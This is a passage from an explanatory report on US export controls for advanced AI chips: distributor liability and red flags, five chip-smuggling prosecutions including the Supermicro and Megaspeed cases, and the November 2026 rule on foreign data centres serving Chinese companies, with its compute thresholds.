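- The seller cannot find out where the chips will be installed, or where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.
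- A customer that rents out computing power cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China.

Chinese ownership is not itself one of these red flags. One red flag is a customer whose headquarters or parent the seller cannot identify, but a Los Angeles company that openly names its parent in Beijing does not raise it. The last red flag on the list could apply to such a company if it rented servers to Chinese users, even if the servers stayed in Virginia.

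Some of the red flags are too broad to mean much on their own. The first on BIS's list is that a "domestic or foreign" customer received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022. Read literally, this would cover nearly every AI company founded since then. A distributor that sells to a young company has not broken the law, but it has a reason to look for other signs.

BIS also recommends that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It advises sellers to tell both domestic and foreign customers about the export restrictions and ask them to certify who will use the chips and for what. For data centres, it suggests a site visit or an independent audit. Skipping any of these steps is not in itself a violation unless another rule requires it.

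*US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the May 2025 guidance as giving exporters "knowledge" that can trigger licence requirements. If this means that publishing a list of red flags gives every seller knowledge of a violation, it goes too far, because the list contains no facts about any particular customer. But a distributor that accepted an order for 500 servers from a virtual office would now struggle to convince BIS that it had not realised why the address mattered.

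### When the buyer arranges the shipping

A sale that looks domestic can still be an export. Suppose a company in Singapore buys servers from the San Jose distributor and sends its own freight forwarder to collect them. The distributor's staff load the servers onto a truck in California, just as they would for a local customer. But the servers are going to a buyer abroad, so this is a "routed export", in which a foreign buyer's agent arranges the shipment.

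Under section 758.3 of the EAR, the American seller is normally the exporter in such a deal. It must work out whether the shipment needs a licence and, if so, obtain one. The foreign buyer can take over this duty in writing, and its agent in the United States then becomes the exporter. This is why BIS, in defining a forwarding agent, notes that the agent and the exporter "may be the same" in a routed export.

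A seller that hands over the licensing duty must still give the buyer or its agent the chips' classification on request, along with any other information it knows will affect whether a licence is needed. General Prohibition Ten also applies. The seller therefore can't sign a form that makes the freight forwarder responsible and then ignore an email about a final delivery in Shenzhen.

If the distributor sells the servers to an American company that then sells them abroad, the American company is normally the exporter. A Chinese group's Californian subsidiary counts as an American company for this purpose. Buying through the subsidiary therefore moves the licensing duty from the distributor to a company the group controls.

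BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. In August 2022, before the first chip rules came out, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. These "is informed" letters bind only the companies that receive them, so two sellers of the same server can have different duties. BIS also sends letters warning companies that particular customers may be diverting goods. Such a letter does not ban domestic sales to the customer, but the recipient would find it very hard to deny later that it had seen a red flag.

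A company that receives a letter from BIS requiring a licence cannot safely avoid the requirement through a domestic sale. Suppose BIS tells a distributor that it needs a licence to ship to a certain data centre in Thailand, and the distributor sells the servers to an American middleman so that the middleman can deliver them there. The letter might not bind the middleman, but section 764.2(h) forbids any transaction made "with intent to evade" the export rules.

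### One sale, three versions

Suppose the San Jose distributor sells 40 H200 servers, at $300,000 each, to the Los Angeles subsidiary of a Beijing company. The subsidiary later ships all of them to Shenzhen without a licence. The subsidiary has broken the law, but whether the distributor has too depends on what happened before the sale.

A distributor that sells servers to a Beijing company's American subsidiary has almost certainly committed no violation if it saw no warning signs and didn't know the servers would be exported. Suppose the subsidiary names its parent, explains that it will rent computing power to American hospitals, and provides a contract for space and power at a data centre in Virginia. The distributor installs the servers there, and three months later the subsidiary secretly removes and exports them. The distributor had no duty to investigate a plausible account just because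 the parent was in Beijing. It may spend some time answering investigators' questions, and it must refuse if someone in Shenzhen asks for spare parts.

Suppose a two-month-old foreign-owned subsidiary asks a distributor to deliver servers to a freight forwarder's warehouse near the port. It will not name a data centre, refuses installation and pays from an account in Hong Kong. When an employee of the distributor asks where the servers are going, the sales manager replies, "Don't ask." BIS would have a good case that the distributor was aware that an illegal export was highly probable, and could seek a civil penalty of up to $24 million and a ban on exporting.

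The manager's reply could also support a smuggling charge, because it suggests that the manager deliberately avoided finding out. A criminal case under ECRA would be harder, since prosecutors would have to prove that the manager knew the sale was unlawful. Without the reply, the distributor might argue that it had been careless but had not realised what was happening. If the only warning sign were the subsidiary's age, BIS would probably have no case.

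**The buyer says the servers are going to Shenzhen.** The sale may still be legal, because BIS can license exports of H200 chips to China. The salesperson should ask to see the licence. If the subsidiary has a valid licence that covers the shipment, the distributor can go ahead. If the subsidiary admits it has none and the distributor sells anyway, the distributor has broken General Prohibition Ten, even if customs officers seize the servers before they leave the country.

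The distributor could then face the same $24 million civil penalty and export ban, and the salesperson could face up to ten years in prison for smuggling. If the salesperson knew the sale was unlawful, the maximum sentence under ECRA is 20 years, and the distributor could also have to forfeit the $12 million it received. Prosecutors could prove wilfulness much more easily if the salesperson had changed the delivery address on the order from Shenzhen to Virginia.

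## How are chips bought in the United States and smuggled abroad prosecuted?

When people buy AI chips in the United States and smuggle them to China, prosecutors usually charge them with conspiracy, smuggling or both. These charges can cover the purchase as well as the shipment, so defendants rarely benefit from the fact that the purchase needed no licence. Schemes that start with a domestic purchase are harder to notice, though, because neither the buyer nor the seller has to tell the government about the sale.

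By 16 November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The statement does not name the defendants. Five publicly announced cases account for 13 people and one company, and prosecutors added a fourteenth person to the largest case on 8 December.

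### The five cases

| Case | Chips and value | Purchase inside the United States | Charges | Evidence of knowledge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | H100s and other chips worth tens of millions of dollars | ALX acquired the chips; prosecutors announced no charge against a supplier | Violating ECRA | More than 20 shipments and a trail of payments | Prosecutors charged Geng and Yang in August 2025 |
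| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s stopped | Janford bought from Brian Raymond's company in Alabama | Export violations, smuggling, money laundering | A property company with no property business | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | Hao Global acquired chips; the wider network allegedly used straw purchasers | Smuggling and unlawful export; separate conspiracy charges against Gong and Yuan | Guilty pleas; false brand labels | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
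| EarthMade Computer, California | Servers worth more than $300 million | EarthMade bought the servers | Export conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | False documents about users and destinations | Agents arrested Greg Lui in October 2026 |
| Liaw and others, New York | About $2.5 billion worth of servers bought, at least $510 million worth diverted | None; a company in Southeast Asia ordered from the maker | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, smuggle and defraud the United States | Messages, false records, dummy servers | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |

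Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have admitted guilt. The allegations against the other defendants come from charging documents, and prosecutors still have to prove them.

In the simplest case, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly used their El Monte company, ALX, to export chips from October 2022, when the controls began, until July 2025. Agents arrested both on 2 August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that the shipments allegedly included H100s, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling* puts their total value at tens of millions of dollars.

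The Janford case involves the clearest domestic sale. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Raymond's company, Bitworks, legally bought Nvidia chips and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and sold them to Janford Realtor in Tampa. It values the whole scheme at about $3.89 million, which makes it by far the smallest of the five. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes Janford as a front that two of the defendants owned and used to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

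Neither the sale to Bitworks nor the sale to Janford needed a licence. Prosecutors charged Raymond anyway, alleging that Bitworks supplied the chips for illegal export as part of the conspiracy.

In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop describes the same sum as sales to Chinese businesses, but some of the chips may never have left the United States. Dallas Express' *Houston Man Pleads Guilty in $160M Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Ring* reports that authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, and that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

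Hsu's plea does not establish the guilt of the other two men. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, with conspiracy to smuggle, and Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT services company, with conspiracy to violate the export rules. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) reports that workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictional brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping the chips. A company that planned to install the chips in Virginia would have no obvious reason to relabel them.

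The EarthMade case is larger, at more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Greg Lui allegedly used the company to buy servers in 2023 and 2024 and send them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that named permitted users and destinations. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies normally charge to move servers rather than pay for them, so prosecutors will probably use these payments to argue that Lui knew the declared customers were false.

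### The Supermicro case

In the New York case, unlike the other four, the smuggling did not depend on a domestic purchase. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Supermicro, a server maker in San Jose. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

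The department says the Southeast Asian company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 came to $2.5 billion. News reports often give this as the amount smuggled, but prosecutors have put a figure on only part of the diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors have unusually detailed evidence of concealment. The defendants allegedly prepared thousands of non-working replicas to show Supermicro's inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another person preparing some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial numbers.

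Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the sealed indictment to 17 March 2026 and its release to 19 March. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that the three defendants were associated with the company. Supermicro is not a defendant.

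Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The judge has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 because Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, and its response could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

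### The Megaspeed investigation

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors connected the Supermicro case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In a revised indictment, they added the Chinese executive Shuwei Shao as a defendant and accused Shao of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to send servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

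The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Supermicro's compliance staff put a hold on dealings with Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

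If the text is genuine, it is strong evidence that Liaw hid the buyer's identity from the company. But Megaspeed was in Singapore, so prosecutors will need other evidence to prove that Liaw knew the servers were going to China, such as the alleged messages about delivery locations there.

Megaspeed is not a defendant and has called its business "legitimate and lawful". Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November 2026, but investigations were continuing.

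The investigation has also become a political dispute in the United States because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). House Democrats asked the Commerce Department on 19 November how much influence Nvidia had over the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part in smuggling, and the attorney general has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

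### When does the crime begin?

Suppose a buyer in Los Angeles agrees in March to supply 40 servers to a customer in Shenzhen without a licence. The buyer orders the servers from a San Jose distributor in April, enters a false destination in an export filing in May and delivers them to an airline in June. The agreement in March may already have been a crime, even though the buyer had not yet bought the servers.

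An agreement to smuggle chips abroad can itself be a criminal conspiracy. The general federal conspiracy law also requires a step to advance the plan, such as ordering the servers, but the conspiracy provision of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not mention one. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), a money-laundering case, the Supreme Court held that a similarly worded law did not require such a step, so prosecutors could argue that the agreement alone violates ECRA.

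The April purchase can be a separate crime under the smuggling statute. Prosecutors would probably have to wait longer to charge the buyer with attempted export. Servers have many lawful uses, so an order for 40 of them is weak evidence that someone has begun to export them. The case for an attempt is much stronger once the buyer has changed the labels and booked a flight.

A buyer who lies to a distributor when purchasing chips may be committing wire fraud. Filing false export information later is also a crime, even if the chips never leave the United States.

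Whether the purchase itself was illegal depends on when the buyer decided to export. If a company bought servers in April to install in Virginia and decided in June to export them instead, the April purchase remains lawful. A smuggler can falsely claim to have changed its plans in the same way, and prosecutors then need evidence of its intent from before the purchase, such as a message from Shenzhen or a deposit from the final customer.

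A conspiracy charge can cover the period before any chips reach China. In the Janford case, prosecutors allege a conspiracy that began in September 2023, about a year before the first of the two completed exports, which took place between October 2024 and January 2025.

### What can agents seize before the chips leave?

ECRA lets federal officers search, detain and seize controlled goods when they believe someone is about to export them illegally. The officers generally need a warrant to enter a private warehouse, and a judge will want evidence of the planned export. Forty servers in a Chinese-owned company's warehouse do not show that a crime is likely, because the company can legally own and store them.

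Chips are therefore easiest to recover while they are still in the United States, but seizing them at that stage is hard to justify. False labels help justify a seizure because agents can see them before the goods move. A booking with a freight forwarder or a payment from the customer in China also helps.

Agents also have to choose when to act. If they seize the servers in April, they keep the chips in the country but may have little proof of where the buyer meant to send them. If they wait for the export filing, they get better evidence but risk losing track of the shipment.

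Prosecutors can still pursue a criminal case after agents seize the chips. In the Janford case, agents stopped the last two alleged shipments, and prosecutors charged them as attempted exports. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police had seized a load of drugs before some defendants joined the plan to deliver it. The Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not automatically end when the government makes its goal impossible. Someone who joins a smuggling scheme after agents have secretly taken the servers can therefore still be guilty of conspiracy.

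### Why do prosecutors rarely charge the original seller?

Of the 14 people in these five cases, only three allegedly acted for the seller: Raymond at Bitworks, and Liaw and Chang at Supermicro. The others allegedly bought, brokered, financed or shipped the chips. The only company charged in these cases was Hao Global, which belonged to Hsu. Nvidia was not charged, nor was any server maker or major distributor.

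The main reason is probably that each resale makes it harder to prove a seller knew where the chips were going. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that diverted chips likely leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". The claim suits Nvidia, but it fits the Janford case, in which at least two companies bought the equipment before anyone allegedly exported it. It fits the Supermicro case less well, because prosecutors say a co-founder of the manufacturer knew the real destination.

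Smugglers also have good reason to deceive the seller, especially a large one with compliance staff. Prosecutors often treat a deceived seller as a witness, because its employees can explain what the buyer told them and produce the order forms. Those employees may be less willing to help if the government is threatening to charge them.

US courts can still hold a company criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even against company policy. Supermicro, which made the sales at issue, could be charged on this basis. But the alleged plot was partly meant to deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff, and the company says it is cooperating. Prosecutors consider facts like these when deciding whether to charge a company. A grand jury subpoena for Supermicro's records does not show that they intend to charge it.

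BIS can also pursue sellers in civil cases, which are easier to prove. The Commerce Department says its monetary penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. It gave no separate figure for chips.

### What happens to the evidence abroad?

Once the chips have left the United States, investigators can lose access to the best evidence of where they went. BIS officers generally need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore. Chinese law bars people and companies in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without the Chinese government's approval. As the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show, even an inspection can mislead officers if they cannot test the machines or check the serial numbers against reliable records.

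Much evidence stays in the United States. The distributor has the purchase order, the bank has payment records, and customs officials have the export filing. Agents may also find messages on a defendant's phone. If prosecutors charge conspiracy, they do not have to show a jury every server or trace each one to where it was finally installed.

Prosecutors can find it harder to reach defendants abroad than to obtain records. Chang is a Taiwanese citizen and Shao is believed to be in China, and both remain fugitives. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, though a judge can suspend that deadline for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from a foreign government. Neither rule helps prosecutors much if the foreign government never sends the evidence or the defendant never travels.

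The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours should make some future cases easier to prove. If investigators found that EarthMade had shipped a server to Malaysia in 2023 or 2024, they had to show that it was really going to China or another forbidden recipient. For most new shipments, prosecutors can charge a deliberate unlicensed export to Malaysia without proving what happened after the server arrived.

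### Does the lawful purchase make prosecution harder?

The lawful purchase makes some cases harder to prosecute, but the five cases provide little evidence that it stops prosecutors from bringing charges. Prosecutors charged the buyer in all four cases that began with a domestic purchase, and in the Janford case they also charged the domestic seller.

Buying the chips domestically doesn't clearly explain the delays either. About two years and ten months passed between the first alleged ALX shipments and the arrests, compared with roughly three years in the EarthMade case and a little over two in the Janford case. The alleged Supermicro conspiracy relied on foreign orders and recorded exports, but charges still came about two years and five months after it began around October 2023. Five cases are too few to measure an effect, but these delays seem to reflect the general difficulty of finding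 smugglers more than a special problem with domestic sales.

A licence requirement based on Chinese ownership would also have missed most of the domestic buyers in these cases. Two people living in California ran ALX. Lui, also a Californian, owned EarthMade. Hsu is an American citizen. Two defendants, one of them a US citizen, owned Janford. None of these companies is known to have had a parent headquartered in China. The closest match is Yuan's Virginia company, reportedly the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company.

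Requiring a licence for the purchase itself would help prosecutors more when they have little direct evidence of intent. If a Chinese-owned company in Los Angeles needed a licence to buy servers, prosecutors could charge it for deliberately buying them without one, even if they could not prove that it planned to export them. Under current law, they have to connect the purchase to an illegal export, often without any official record of who was supposed to use the servers or where.

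The guilty pleas don't settle how much this matters in court, because defendants who plead guilty usually give up the chance to argue that their conduct was lawful. Liaw's trial probably won't settle it either, because the main purchases were made from abroad.

Older cases about other goods suggest that having bought the goods in the United States is not a strong defence. In *United States v. Zhi Yong Guo* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a Beijing businessman's convictions for conspiring and attempting to export thermal cameras to China without a licence. An associate had bought the cameras in the United States. The court rejected an argument that the export rules were too vague, partly because prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew the export was illegal.

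That requirement can also defeat a prosecution. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), another appeals court reversed a man's conviction for trying to export rifle scopes to Indonesia, because the evidence did not show that he knew he needed a licence. His knowledge would have mattered just as much if he had bought the scopes abroad. A chip smuggler would find this argument harder to make, because the controls on Nvidia's chips are much better known than the classification of a rifle scope.

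### How many chips do smugglers take to China?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS produced these figures by running simulations across ranges of plausible assumptions. The upper end is more than ten times the lower end, so the median is a rough estimate rather than a measurement.

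C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Both counts include only transactions that C4ADS could find in records.

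C4ADS says these findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, and the criminal cases support this. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers worth at least $510 million in a few weeks, about 38 times the value of all the shipments C4ADS found over three years. At about $30,000 a chip, the average price in the university purchases, the chips in CNAS's median estimate would be worth a little over $4 billion. The comparison is rough, but the two methods produce very different estimates.

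Figures for Megaspeed are even harder to interpret. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, while Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports suspicions that it funnelled at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The first figure counts imports, which could be lawful, and nobody has proved the second in court. Rogelberg also cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but these are for data-centre capacity that Chinese companies lease, so they cannot be added to an estimate of smuggling.

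None of these estimates separates chips that smugglers bought in the United States from those they bought elsewhere. Among the criminal cases, the four that began with domestic purchases involve roughly half a billion dollars' worth of chips. As a crude calculation, that is about a sixth of the total for all the cases if the Supermicro case counts as $2.5 billion, but about half if it counts only as the $510 million that prosecutors specifically say reached China in those weeks.

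Even this range is weak evidence about smuggling as a whole, because US agents can more easily find and arrest people who live in the United States. Domestic buyers may therefore make up a larger share of defendants than of smugglers. The pattern may also change. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher Rogelberg interviewed, expects smugglers to shift towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe now that exports to several Southeast Asian countries need licences.

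Trade data cannot supply the missing information, because lawful and unlawful exports can look the same. Customs records might show a server leaving California, but not how many American companies had bought and resold it before then.

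## Can Chinese companies use advanced chips that stay in the United States?

Chinese companies can generally use advanced AI chips in US data centres without an export licence. They can buy the chips through an American subsidiary or rent them from a cloud provider. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but only if the data centres are abroad. Researchers estimate that US data centres provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips.

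### Owning and renting

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to train a language model on 1,000 H200 chips in Virginia. Its Los Angeles subsidiary could buy the servers and install them in a Virginia data centre, and engineers in Beijing could then log in remotely. The company could instead rent the same number of chips from an American cloud provider. It would not need a subsidiary, because the provider keeps the servers and the customer only sends programs and data and receives results.

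The purchase is a domestic sale, so the licence requirements for the chips do not apply. The rental is not an export either, because the EAR cover goods, software and technology, and BIS treats computing power as a service. BIS (2009) took this position in an advisory opinion about companies that rented out computers for storing data or running set programs. According to DeButts's (2014) summary of the opinion, the provider stays outside the rules as long as it does not itself export controlled software or technology. BIS (2014) applied the same view to online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it.

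In the 2009 opinion, BIS also told providers that they did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, according to the Japanese website Timewell. BIS wrote the opinion 13 years before the first AI chip controls, when few people were thinking about renting computers to train powerful AI models. By October 2023, a commenter had warned BIS that cloud rental could undermine its controls on supercomputers. Timewell reports that BIS acknowledged the gap and put off dealing with it.

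Owning and renting chips differ more in practice than in law. Ownership gives the US government more reason to worry about smuggling, because a subsidiary can move, sell or ship abroad the servers it owns, while a company that rents never has the hardware. Ownership also gives the Chinese parent more security, because a provider can close a renter's account, while a subsidiary with its own servers needs only space, power and a network connection.

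In both arrangements, the finished model can leave the country even though the chips do not. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights no longer applies, so the Beijing company can usually copy a model from Virginia to its own computers without a licence.

### What the law still restricts

A US data centre can still export software or technology without moving any chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS has not treated remote use of software on a US server as an export if the foreign user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. The cloud provider would be exporting if it emailed the Beijing company a controlled program to install on the company's own machines. The deemed export rule also applies to controlled technology shown to foreign staff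 inside the data centre, whoever owns the servers.

Some uses are restricted wherever the chips are. Section 744.6 of the EAR limits what US persons may do to support certain weapons programmes, even when nothing is exported. Timewell notes that, under the 2009 opinion, a cloud service outside the EAR could still need a licence if the provider knew it would help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons.

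The same section restricts support for Chinese military intelligence. An American cloud provider would need a licence to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency if it knew who the customer was, even if every chip stayed in Virginia. The Beijing company's Los Angeles subsidiary would need one too, since it counts as a US person. But this restriction covers only one part of China's armed forces, and a provider that never looks at what its customers are running will seldom know enough for the licence requirement to apply.

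The Entity List has little effect on rentals for the same reason it has little effect on domestic sales. A company on the list, such as Inspur, could therefore apparently rent computing power in the United States without a BIS licence, provided it received no controlled software or technology. Treasury's blocking sanctions would stop such a rental, because they cover services as well as goods.

### How the November 2026 rule works

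BIS's new control is in section 744.24 of the EAR. Suppose an American cloud company wants to send 1,000 H200s to its data centre in Tokyo and rent them to a company in Hangzhou. Japan is not on the list of countries for which these chips need a licence, and the headquarters test does not apply, because the recipient is American. Under the new section the cloud company needs a licence anyway, because all of the following are true:

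- The items are advanced AI chips or servers containing them. The section also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory on its own.
- The company is exporting them. A reexport or an in-country transfer would count too.
- They are going to a data centre that provides computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.
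- The computing power it provides to such companies comes to more than 12,000,000 TPP.
- The exporter knows this at the time of the shipment.

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption matters for ByteDance, whose business depends on such systems. BIS reviews applications for other uses case by case and may grant them.

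The threshold applies to the computing power that the data centre provides to Chinese companies, not to the size of the shipment. According to Morrison Foerster, even a single server could need a licence if it were going to a data centre that already exceeded the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A foreign company also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

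The section also covers changes after delivery. If the Tokyo data centre at first served only Japanese hospitals and later switched to serving the Hangzhou company, its operator would then need a licence, even if it had taken no part in the original export. BIS can require this because the switch counts as an in-country transfer.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

It takes about 760 H200s to pass the threshold, or about 330 of the newer B200s, a common type of Blackwell chip.

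Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. This gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, consistent with BIS's decision in January 2026 to put the H200 in a class of chips below 21,000. A data centre therefore passes the threshold of 12,000,000 with its 758th chip (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96), which takes 95 servers at eight chips each.

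The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by 36,000 gives 333.3, so the 334th chip, in the 42nd server, passes the threshold. The number of chips needed to pass it will keep falling as chips get faster, unless BIS raises the threshold. A company can do useful work with 300 B200s, such as adapting an existing model to its own business, but training a leading model from scratch takes many thousands.

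### Why a chip in Virginia never triggers the rule

The licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A delivery from San Jose to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. A delivery to Virginia from a factory in Taiwan isn't either, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. BIS's summary of the rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but that phrase describes the data centre and doesn't extend the requirement to other kinds of delivery.

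A later change of customer does not trigger a licence requirement for chips in the United States. If a data centre in Virginia stops serving American hospitals and rents the same chips to the Hangzhou company, it changes their end use, as the operator in Tokyo did, but this is not an in-country transfer because that term covers only foreign countries. The American cloud company in the earlier example could therefore keep its 1,000 H200s in the United States and rent them to the same customer without a licence.

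If the company linked its sites in Virginia and Tokyo, BIS might count the computing power of both when deciding whether a shipment of chips to Tokyo needed a licence. The chips in Virginia would need a licence only if somebody later sent them abroad.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres "in third countries". BIS argues in the rule that powerful AI models could help China's military and intelligence services develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. It calls the new control "a logical extension" of the headquarters test.

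All of this would apply equally to a model trained in Virginia. BIS gave no reason for leaving out American data centres, either in its announcement or in the rule's opening summary. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

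The most likely explanation is legal. BIS can put conditions on a data centre in Tokyo because American chips have to be exported there. Supplying a data centre in Virginia involves no export, so BIS can't set conditions that way, and ECRA doesn't clearly give it power over renting out the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give it that power.

### Existing services and the 90-day deadline

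Data centres abroad that already supplied Chinese companies with more than the threshold amount before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. An operator that applies in time may still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Many have a lot to lose, because Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

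An operator that keeps serving these customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threatens the operator's future chip purchases, over which BIS has the most power. BIS would have a harder case over chips that have been running in Jakarta for a year, because it would have to show that continuing an existing service counts as a new in-country transfer.

BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres of this kind. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable" and advises companies to consider objecting during the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

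The companies have a strong case that the rentals themselves were legal. BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, and Wiley concludes that before November the controls did not bar foreign data centres from serving customers in countries such as China. In May 2026, Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal".

The shipments that supplied those data centres are easier to question. In the rule, BIS describes the existing headquarters test as covering chips exported "for entities" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, which could include more than chips exported *to* them. On the broadest reading, a Malaysian company that imported servers for ByteDance's use would have needed a licence all along. But if the headquarters test already covered such a deal, BIS probably would not have needed a new section for it, and the word "extension" suggests that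 the section adds something to the existing control.

A cloud provider that has rented chips in Virginia to the same customers faces neither the deadline nor this dispute.

### How much do Chinese companies use chips in the United States?

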